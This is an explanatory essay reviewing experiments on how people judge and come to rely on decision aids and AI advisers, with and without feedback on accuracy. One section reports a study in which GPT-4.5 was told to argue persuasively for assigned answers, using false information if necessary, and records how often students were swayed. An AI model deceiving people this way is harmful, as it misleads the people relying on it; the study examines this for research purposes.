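Researchers have found that feedback on single cases can help or hurt people's performance. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane in which people judged cases from several unreliable clues and did worse when they learned the correct answers. In the probability matching experiments that Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) review, people often failed to choose the more likely option every time, even when they had all the information they needed at the start, but seeing outcomes made them choose it more often. Experience also seems to help in some games. A 1987 study by Keren, which Sieck and Arkes describe, found that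 expert bridge players judged their chances of making a contract very accurately, while less experienced players were overconfident.

### Which feedback reduced overconfidence?

Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether people would use a statistical aid more if they thought less of their own judgement. Participants played a new lawyer predicting whether prospective jurors supported letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey. Participants saw five facts about each one, such as age, political party and attendance at religious services. They then predicted the juror's view and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their prediction was right.

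Participants could also click to see the prediction of an equation that the researchers had fitted to other people's survey answers. The instructions said that the equation had been right for 77% of those people and might do slightly worse on new ones. It was right on 74% of the cases in the experiments. Each experiment began with a long block of practice cases and ended with 60 test cases without feedback. The table shows how people with access to the equation did on the test cases.

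| Experiment | Feedback before the test | Looked at the equation | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 43% | 65% | 77% |
| 1 | Correct answers | 30% | 65% | 76% |
| 2 | Correct answers | 29% | 67% | 74% |
| 2 | Correct answers, with prompts to review disagreements | 39% | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | Correct answers, with a graph of confidence and accuracy | 26% | 67% | 73% |
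| 2 | Correct answers, prompts and graph | 48% | 68% | 74% |
| 3 | None | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | Graph of confidence and accuracy, with questions to answer from memory | 68% | 68% | 74% |

In Experiment 1, learning the correct answers to 120 practice cases did not make 114 students less overconfident or more accurate on the test. Those who received this feedback also looked at the equation less often, as Arkes and colleagues' result would suggest, but the difference could be due to chance.

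After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked participants how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. They explained in the instructions that in such cases either the participant or the equation had to be right. Participants without feedback said 61%, and those with feedback said 49%. Both groups were actually right about a quarter of the time.

These disagreements account for nearly all of the equation's advantage. Participants in Experiment 1 agreed with it on about 80% of cases, which leaves 12 disagreements in a test of 60. They would have been right on three of those, and the equation on the other nine. On the other 48 cases, both gave the same prediction, so participants could not learn from the result which was better. They would have noticed even fewer disagreements because they seldom looked at the equation. Someone who looked at it on 30% of the 120 practice cases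 and disagreed with it on a fifth of those would have seen about seven.

In Experiment 2, Sieck and Arkes tried to draw people's attention to their disagreements with the equation. All 148 participants received the correct answers during practice. Some also had to stop every 40 cases and say whether they had been right in at least half of those disagreements. These people looked at the equation more often in the later test, but they were just as overconfident as before. Sieck and Arkes think that looking at the equation during practice may simply have made it more familiar and so more acceptable.

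Other participants in Experiment 2 saw a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy on the practice cases. The graph also showed their accuracy on the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. It gave them close to the comparison that Steyvers and Kumar suspect people lack, but it had no significant effect on their confidence, accuracy or use of the equation. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some people dismissed the practice cases as unusually hard and that others ignored the graph.

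In Experiment 3, 75 students practised without correct answers and without the equation. Half of them then saw a graph of their confidence and accuracy. This time they had to recall both figures from memory, say whether they should be more or less confident, and work out by how much. They then looked at the equation on 68% of the test cases, compared with 48% in the other group, and got 68% right, compared with 64%. The gap between their confidence and accuracy fell from 10 percentage points to 6.

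The result supports part of Steyvers and Kumar's proposal. People relied more on an aid that was better than them after learning how they had done without it, much as they did after practice on hard displays in Liang and colleagues' dot task. But the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because accuracy rose, since average confidence in the test was 74% in both groups. Sieck and Arkes explain that people who look at the equation more may adopt some of its confidence, which averaged 75%. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence slightly, from 74.6% to 71.1%, which barely met a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

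Even after this feedback, people thought they had been right 54% of the time when they disagreed with the equation, when the true figure was about 20%. They had learned something about their general accuracy but didn't apply it to these disagreements, where it mattered most. One participant's comment suggests why. This person felt more confident when the equation agreed with their first guess, went with their instinct when it disagreed, and followed the equation only when they had no idea. Someone who uses an aid this way rarely benefits from its corrections.

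Beliefs about accuracy were probably not the only influence. In Experiment 1, people with more favourable attitudes to statistics looked at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54). The relationship was weaker in Experiment 2 and not statistically reliable in Experiment 3.

People may learn more from overall results than from single results if they compare the right things. In the experiment reported in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, people used a decision rule more after seeing overall results with and without it. Describing the rule's performance to them also increased their use of it, but by less.

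### When people can't see the alternative

Sieck and Arkes could tell participants the correct answer to every case, whatever the participants had decided. At work, whether people learn the correct answer often depends on what they decided. If the woman with the inbox pays an invoice, she will probably learn in time whether it was forged. If she mistakes a new customer's genuine enquiry for a fraud and deletes it, she may never learn of her error.

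In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan consider someone who supervises a machine through repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who wants to make the best choice for each case. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* explains that the supervisor doesn't always find out whether the machine was right, especially after deciding against further action. The table shows what a doctor can learn from each case if she always acts on her own judgement.

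| Machine's recommendation | Doctor's judgement | Action | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether both were right |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy | Which of them was right |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing at the time |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing at the time |

Suppose the machine is better than the doctor only because it finds cancers that she misses. In these cases it recommends a biopsy and she doesn't perform one, so she won't learn that it was right unless the patient later returns with symptoms. But she does see every cancer that she catches and it misses. She could weigh all her evidence fairly and still conclude that the machine was worse. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that a person who keeps overruling a better machine may therefore not be averse to machines at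 all.

If the doctor follows the machine without first forming her own view, she may similarly fail to learn how good her own judgement is. An early preference for either one would then give her evidence mainly about the one she preferred.

The comparison is even harder when the benefit of an AI is speed or quality. If the woman with the inbox uses an AI to draft a difficult letter in 40 minutes, she can't look up how long the letter would have taken her alone. She could write it again without the AI, but she would already know what to say, so it wouldn't be a fair comparison.

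### Giving up on an AI too soon

Bad luck can also cause a lasting mistake if it stops people from collecting more evidence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They proposed that this effect, rather than people's character, may explain why people seem to dislike risk and change.

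In the inbox example, the tool is right on 80% of doubtful messages and the woman on 65%. Suppose this time she knows her own accuracy but has no firm opinion of the tool, so she judges it by its record. She tries it on five messages and learns whether it was right about each. If it gets at least four right, she keeps using it. If it gets three or fewer right, its record is at most 60%, which is below her 65%, so she switches it off.

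A tool this good has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer of its first five messages right. The table shows what would happen to many people in her position over 100 messages.

| First five messages | Share of people | Believed accuracy of the tool after 100 messages | Messages right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer right | 26% | 55% | 64.5 |
| Four or five right | 74% | 80% | 80.4 |

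Everyone followed the same reasonable policy and drew an accurate conclusion from what they saw. The lucky group first overrated the tool because it got an average of 89% of their first five messages right. They kept using it, saw how often it usually made mistakes, and ended up with a nearly accurate opinion. The unlucky group stopped using it, so their opinion stayed 25 percentage points too low.

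The opposite error, overestimating the tool, doesn't last in the same way. If the tool were right only half the time, 19% of people would see it get at least four of the first five messages right and would continue to use it. They would then see it fail on about half of the later messages and could stop. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell makes the general point that learners who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

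*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that this happens even if people only use an option less after a bad start, rather than giving it up completely. People in the unlucky group who continued to check one message in ten would have seen only about 15 of the tool's verdicts by the hundredth message, and on average they would still think it was right 71% of the time. The article also mentions research that applies the idea to online reviews. Customers avoid badly reviewed products and so never write the better reviews that might correct the average.

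For the hot stove effect to occur with an AI, early errors must make people use it less, and using it less must keep them from seeing its later successes. It is uncertain whether the first condition holds. Many people in the 2015 experiments bet against a model after seeing it err, but Liang and colleagues found that people who had met early errors often kept asking for suggestions. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied 87 people who made a series of forecasts and received some bad advice from an otherwise good algorithm. They did not find that people turned against the algorithm right after the bad advice, and their estimates suggested that reliance grew over time. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest drop in reliance after bad advice.

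Experts may react more strongly to an AI's successes and failures. In *Training and AI Aversion*, people trained in a prediction task were slightly more willing to use an AI's advice than people with equivalent experience but no training. They also responded more to its record, giving its advice less weight after seeing it do worse than they had, and more after seeing it do better. Strong reactions in both directions would correct themselves as long as these experts kept looking at the advice, but an expert who stopped looking after an early failure would not see the AI's later successes.

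An apparent loss of trust after an AI seems to make an obvious mistake can also have other causes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, whose participants never learned the correct answers, examined cases in which the AI contradicted someone who was already nearly certain and who then barely changed their mind. On the next task, these people revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Most of this gap probably arose because stubborn people ignore the AI both before and after it contradicts them. Adjusting for differences between people, between rounds, and in how far the advice was from the person's own view reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although the average revision towards the advice was still slightly smaller.

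The second condition depends on the tool's design. If the tool displays its verdict above every message, the woman can notice when it catches a fraud she missed, even after she has stopped trusting it. But if she has to open the tool to see its verdict, she won't notice these successes once she stops opening it. An experiment that keeps showing people the advice, as this last one did, can measure whether errors make them less willing to rely on the AI, but not whether they then miss its successes.

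### Experience at work

Professionals often abandon accurate aids, even after using them. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1987 study by Corey and Merenstein of an equation that estimated whether emergency patients had acute heart disease. US hospitals were admitting about 250,000 people without heart disease to coronary care units each year, and the equation was very good at distinguishing patients who had the disease from those who didn't. For part of the study, doctors in one emergency room had to use it. When the researchers made it optional, the doctors used it on only 2.8% of patients.

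These doctors had already worked with the equation. Sieck and Arkes give one possible explanation, taken from Yates and colleagues. An aid may be right about 87% of patients and a doctor about 74%, but the doctor can't tell from the patient in front of her whether this is a case where the aid is right and she is wrong. The benefit appears only in totals that a doctor on a shift doesn't see. The doctors may also have found it a nuisance to enter each patient's history and heart readings into a formula. The 2.8% figure measures only what they did, so we can't tell from it what they believed or which reason mattered more.

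Graham and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and use in a 2001 survey of American emergency doctors. Of those surveyed, 96% had heard of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple and effective aid for diagnosing fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

Software developers have made the opposite mistake. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

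The developers had done the work themselves and knew when they had started and finished, but this barely changed their belief. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Each developer had about 15 tasks, which differed so much in size that one person could hardly have noticed a 19% difference by comparing them. METR could estimate it because it had assigned the tasks at random and combined the results of all 16 developers. The trial shows that people can use an AI repeatedly and still be wrong about whether it helps them. It doesn't show that people overrate an AI's accuracy, because it measured time and not correct answers.

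METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR considered both unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

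METR thought it likely that AI was by then speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025. If so, the developers' belief that AI saved them time had become more accurate because the tools had improved, even if they had learned little from experience. Because they were reluctant to work without AI, they also lacked a comparison for judging how much time it saved. People who never work without AI stop seeing what they can do themselves, much as the unlucky users in the hot stove example stop seeing what the tool can do.

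METR's first trial compared what developers expected beforehand with what they believed at the end, but it did not trace how each person's beliefs changed over months of ordinary use. Steyvers and Kumar, citing a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley, write that researchers know little about long-term changes in people's beliefs about AI. Months of use would give people many more cases to learn from than a laboratory session would, but also more time to settle into habits that keep them from seeing how the alternative would have turned out. The AI itself may also change during that time.

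## How do people judge an AI when nobody tells them whether it was right?

People often have to decide how far to rely on an AI without finding out whether it has been right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the examples of college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking, where a long time may pass before anyone can judge a prediction. Jones, Wong and colleagues point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people who ask chatbots for advice mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors.

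They can still use their own answers as evidence. Suppose the woman with the inbox was on the phone to a supplier when his invoice arrived, so she knows it is genuine. If the tool flags it as fraud, she knows the tool is wrong without anyone confirming it. She is rarely this certain, but if the answers she feels confident about are usually right, she can still judge the tool against them.

### How much agreement reveals

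Take only the messages she feels confident about. Write c for the share of them that she judges correctly and A for the tool's accuracy on the same messages. Because there are only two possible verdicts, she and the tool agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, then:

P(agree) = cA + (1 − c)(1 − A)

Suppose 90% of her confident verdicts are right. A tool that is also right 90% of the time will agree with 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a tool that is right half the time will agree with 50%. The better tool has a 45% chance of agreeing with four confident verdicts in a row, and the worse one has a 6% chance, so four agreements favour the better tool by about 7 to 1. If she had learned the truth about each message and the tool had been right all four times, the ratio would be about 10 to 1, so she loses fairly little by using her own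 verdicts.

Agreement becomes less informative as her confident verdicts become less accurate:

| Her confident verdicts that are right | Agreement with a 90% accurate tool | Agreement with a 50% accurate tool | What four agreements in a row favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 50% | The better tool, by 7 to 1 |
| 70% | 66% | 50% | The better tool, by 3 to 1 |
| 55% | 54% | 50% | The better tool, by 1.4 to 1 |
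| 50% | 50% | 50% | Neither |

If her confident verdicts are right only half the time, both tools agree with her equally often, so their agreement with her tells her nothing about their quality. A single disagreement also weakens the evidence for the better tool a good deal. When 90% of her confident verdicts are right, three agreements and one disagreement favour the better tool by only 1.6 to 1.

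In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people estimate an adviser's accuracy with something close to the following calculation, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer treats an adviser who agrees as 95% likely to be right, and one who disagrees as 5% likely. Someone who is only 55% sure uses 55% and 45%, so that case hardly changes their opinion of the adviser. The average of these numbers over many cases is their estimate of the adviser's accuracy.

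This estimate can help a person choose between two AIs, but it can't show that an AI is better than they are. When the AI agrees with the person, its score equals the person's own confidence, and when it disagrees, its score is lower. The AI's average score therefore can't exceed the person's average confidence.

A person who knew their own accuracy could avoid this problem by working backwards from the share of cases on which they and the AI agree, g:

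A = (g + c − 1) / (2c − 1)

Suppose the woman's confident verdicts are right 70% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time, so they agree on 66% of messages. If she knows her own accuracy, the formula gives the tool's true accuracy of 90%. But if she thinks she is right 90% of the time, the same 66% agreement leads her to estimate the tool's accuracy at 70%, well below her estimate of her own. She has made the mistake that Steyvers and Kumar suspected, without anyone showing her an error by the tool, because her overconfidence makes her mistake many of its corrections for errors.

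### Can people tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback?

In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung briefly showed 46 people two boxes of dots and asked which box had more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants rated their confidence, heard from one of four computer-controlled advisers and could then revise their answer. Each adviser had a photograph of a face and a recorded voice.

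Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Within each pair, one adviser was always right when it said it was sure, while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half saw only their overall score after each block, which couldn't show which adviser was better because all four appeared equally often.

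Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent and changed their own confidence more in response to those advisers' advice. They also favoured the advisers whose claims to be sure could be trusted. None of these effects differed reliably between people with and without the tone. The 23 people without it clearly followed the more accurate advisers more, but the effect of accuracy on their ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

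With such small groups, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of tone. Still, people did learn something about the advisers without being told who was right. According to the agreement formula, they would have agreed with the better advisers in about 62% of cases and with the worse ones in about 54%. That gap is small, but they had 100 encounters with each adviser in which to notice it.

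Other kinds of advice can reveal more about an adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events. People could recognise poor advisers without feedback, perhaps because a date such as 1450 for the US constitution is obviously wrong. Advice on a question with only two possible answers can't be so far off.

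### When people and advisers make the same mistakes

In the first dot experiment, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, but an AI's errors may be more similar to its user's. For example, the woman and her tool might both treat any message that quotes a real invoice number as genuine, and so miss the same forgeries.

Agreement can then favour the worse AI. Suppose the woman is right about 70% of messages. A tool that made exactly the same mistakes would always agree with her but be right only 70% of the time. A tool that was right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree with her on only 66% of messages. If she judged the tools by agreement, she would choose the first one, even though it could never correct her mistakes.

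Pescetelli and Yeung tested this in a second experiment with another 46 people. They controlled how often each adviser agreed with participants' right answers and how often it agreed with their wrong ones, so they could vary the advisers' accuracy and rate of agreement separately.

| Adviser | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement |
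|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agreed | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agreed less | 79% | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Less accurate, often agreed | 79% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Less accurate, agreed less | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The second adviser in the table was the most useful when participants were wrong, because it contradicted five out of six of their mistakes, while the third endorsed five out of six. Yet participants without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, whether or not those advisers were accurate. By the researchers' measure, agreement explained about 18% of the variation in these ratings, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy had a small effect on how much participants followed the advisers. This fits the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, because people tend to be surer when they are right, and the accurate advisers agreed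 with them more often in those cases.

Feedback corrected most of this error. Among people who heard the tone, accuracy explained 20% of the variation in ratings and agreement explained 6%. They still gave some credit for agreement in itself, although they could have learned from the tone that agreement didn't make an adviser more accurate.

In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed with participants' right answers more often when participants were confident, another more often when they were unsure, and the third equally often in both cases. People without feedback rated the adviser who agreed more often when they were confident highest. People with feedback rated that adviser lowest and preferred the one who agreed with their right answers more often when they were unsure,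 which was when they most needed help.

This is the most direct evidence that people use their own confidence to judge an adviser, but it isn't conclusive. Among people who got no feedback, the adviser who agreed with their confident answers did reliably better than the neutral adviser, but not reliably better than the one who agreed with their unsure answers. If people were judging by their own confidence, the adviser who agreed with their unsure answers should have received the lowest ratings, but it didn't.

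Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a large group of people who judge each other this way. When feedback was rare and people could choose whom to consult, they came to trust and consult others who shared their bias. Each agreement then strengthened that bias, and the opinions of the two groups with different biases stayed apart for hundreds of rounds. When feedback was available, both groups moved towards accurate beliefs.

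### Agreement with a machine learning model

Lu and Yin tested whether people also judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes their article as one of only a few works on how people rely on AI when feedback is scarce. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They made a first prediction from 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive the person had found the date, then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

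To find cases on which people would feel confident for their first experiment, Lu and Yin ran a pilot study in which 315 people judged samples from a pool of 214 cases. They chose 20 cases on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer, though that answer was sometimes wrong. New participants judged these 20 cases with a model that matched the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The researchers then measured how much participants relied on the model in ten more cases. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right.

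As Lu and Yin had predicted, how much people relied on the model in the last ten cases depended on how often it had agreed with them in the first 20. The experiment shows only that people adjust their reliance according to agreement, though Steyvers and Kumar cite the article, along with Pescetelli and Yeung's, as evidence that people can calibrate their reliance on AI without feedback. Calibration means matching reliance to accuracy, and adjusting to agreement helps with that if people's confident answers are mostly right and the model doesn't share their errors. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could make up for their weaknesses.

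In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. People then relied on the model mostly according to that figure, and how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer had much effect. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Confident disagreements changed people's reliance only if they had also been sure about most of the cases where they agreed with the model. In that situation, they relied on it less. The simple form of the heuristic doesn't predict this, because it counts each case separately.

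### Conversations with assistants that were always wrong

A chatbot also explains its answers, and its explanations could help people judge it or mislead them. Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

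In the first three experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, some assistants always argued for the right answer, some did so half the time and some never did. On the fifth, every assistant argued against the participant's original answer, whatever its record. The main results are the percentages of participants who switched to the assistant's answer on that question.

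| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, conversation | One the person was sure about and had right | No | 38% | | 48% |
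| 3, short hint | One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3, short hint | One the person was sure about and had right | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4, AI adviser | One the person was sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | One the person was sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

All 123 students in Experiment 1's final sample saw the correct answer after each conversation. They relied more on an assistant that had always been right than on one that had never been right. The group whose assistant had been right half the time fell in between, but its differences from the other two groups could be due to chance. Even among students whose assistant had just argued for four wrong answers in a row, 61% accepted its answer in the last conversation. Reliance was high partly because the researchers picked questions for that conversation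 on which students were very unsure, with an average confidence of only 21%. On such questions, about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

Experiment 2 repeated this procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. About nine in ten switched on the last question, and the assistant's record made no difference.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so it compares the two conditions more reliably. Some groups saw only a short statement of the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. The four percentages in the article's abstract (67% and 21% with feedback, 38% and 48% without) come from the 203 students in this experiment who had conversations. They are the shares of students who abandoned a right answer they had been about 95% confident in. They don't measure how often people took advice across all four experiments, or how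 often they accepted good advice.

Feedback therefore protected students whose assistant had always been wrong, but it may have harmed those whose assistant had always been right. These students had good reason to trust it, and two-thirds of them followed its first wrong advice. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and that feedback lowers it rather than raises it. This fits other experiments, in which people had high expectations of an AI before seeing it perform. In Experiment 4, 83% of people whose AI adviser contradicted them on the first question switched to its answer. But feedback also seems to have raised trust. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of students who had seen its record confirmed, but only 38% of those who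 had not.

### Why the students without feedback couldn't tell

These results seem to conflict with the dot experiments, where people recognised better advisers without feedback. The main reason may be that Jones and colleagues had removed agreement as a clue to an assistant's accuracy. For the first four conversations, they chose questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. An assistant that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, and an assistant that was never right did the reverse. Both agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so they looked alike to a student who felt sure of all four answers.

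In the agreement formula, c was exactly 50%, as it was in Experiment 3. It also appears to have been 50% in Experiment 4, where participants had got two of the first four questions right, so an adviser who was always right must have agreed with two of their answers. But everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so they didn't need to rely on agreement. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the questions this way may have kept people from learning. Their experiments without feedback therefore show that students couldn't recognise a bad assistant from its arguments alone, but not what students would have done if agreement had been informative.

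On these questions, agreement would not have helped participants much in judging the AI's accuracy anyway. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. At that rate, four agreements in a row are only 1.4 times as likely with a 90% accurate AI as with a 50% accurate one. People may have the same problem when they ask an AI about other subjects where wrong answers are tempting.

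Students could tell something about the assistant's accuracy from the conversations. When it disagreed with them on the early questions in Experiment 2, 83% accepted its answer if it was always right and 53% if it was never right. They were evidently better at resisting false arguments than true ones on questions they felt sure about. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right assistant as having made fewer errors than the other two (3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the others), but they had followed all three equally on the last question.

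Their beliefs about the assistant had changed a little, but their reliance on it had not. One explanation is that they had almost no opinion of their own on the last question, so following even an assistant they doubted seemed better than guessing. That can't explain Experiment 3, where students felt sure about the last question. But students without feedback in that experiment didn't even report that the worse assistant had made more errors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable unless someone confirms it.

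How far this applies to everyday use is uncertain. The students in the first three experiments all attended one American university, were about 21 years old on average and earned nothing for right answers. They had five short conversations in one sitting. Ordinary assistants aren't usually told to defend a wrong answer, and when they are wrong they may express doubt or back down when challenged. Even with those instructions, the AI advisers in the four experiments backed down in 8% of the conversations where they had to argue for a false answer. When they backed down to someone who had disagreed with them, they persuaded 8% of people, compared with 71% when they held their position.

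### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared an AI with human advisers. The final sample was 386 American adults recruited online, 263 of whom received advice. Their adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. The adviser had been right on either all of the first four questions or half of them. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one.

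Across all five questions, people's final answer was the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including questions on which the adviser agreed with their initial answer. The AI was more persuasive before anyone had seen its record. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

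The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that people trust AI more than human experts. These advisers had to argue for whatever answer the researchers gave them, and they often knew no more than the people they were advising. Even when they argued for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. Feedback could confirm that a human adviser had been right even though the adviser's explanation suggested the right answer was luck.

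Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect an AI to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to its next answer. That would explain why the AI's record, good or bad, mattered more than a person's. It would also fit Lombrozo's suggestion that people think of a model as applying a fixed rule.

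## Do beliefs formed on one task carry over to other tasks and newer models?

In most of the experiments so far, people used an AI for one kind of task, so each result they saw was evidence about the next case. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to get to know. Suppose the woman with the inbox replaces her fraud detector with an assistant that also drafts letters, translates contracts and answers tax questions. She might see it judge 200 invoices but translate only two contracts. For most tasks, she has little or no record of how well it does and has to guess from the tasks she has seen.

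Guesses like this are often right about people. An accountant who can handle a complicated tax return can almost certainly add up a column of figures. But AI systems have often failed at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Particular failures like this disappear as models improve, but the guesses remain risky as long as a model's strengths differ from a person's.

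### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

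When the researchers paired questions at random, most people left their estimates unchanged. To find pairs that would change people's minds, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which ones would. The model predicted an average 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that people would seldom revise their estimate for a hard chemistry question after seeing an AI get a basic question about colour right, but would do so more often after seeing it get the basic question wrong. These are predictions, not direct counts, and the researchers had deliberately gathered many pairs that were likely to change people's minds.

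The item response formula that Kelly and colleagues adapted shows that people have good reason to judge each other this way. Suppose the woman thinks her assistant is either weak (ability a = 0) or strong (a = 2), and watches it try an easy question (difficulty d = −2) or a hard one (d = 2). The slope s is 1.

| What she sees | Chance of this if it is weak | Chance of this if it is strong | What this favours |
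|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 88% | 98% | Strong, by 1.1 to 1 |
| Easy question wrong | 12% | 2% | Weak, by 6.6 to 1 |
| Hard question right | 12% | 50% | Strong, by 4.2 to 1 |
| Hard question wrong | 88% | 50% | Weak, by 1.8 to 1 |

This reasoning goes wrong if the questions people find hard are not the ones the AI tends to get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case in August 2023, when they gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test to ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a version since replaced. It got 82% of the problems right and failed about a fifth of them whether people found them easy or hard.

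Participants in their first experiment predicted how ChatGPT (911 people) or a randomly chosen person (222 people) would do on one of these problems. For every additional 10% of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. An accurate adjustment for ChatGPT would have been close to zero. Participants then saw a result on a second problem. They lost more confidence after a failure on a problem that people find easy, and gained more after a success on one that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, because people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI.

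They found a similar pattern with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated these answers as equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

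The strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than the natural ones did. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, versus 49% of those who had seen natural ones. Few parents in either group then used Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people). Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux argue that its strange mistakes turned people away from a good adviser.

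### Do errors on easy tasks cost more reliance?

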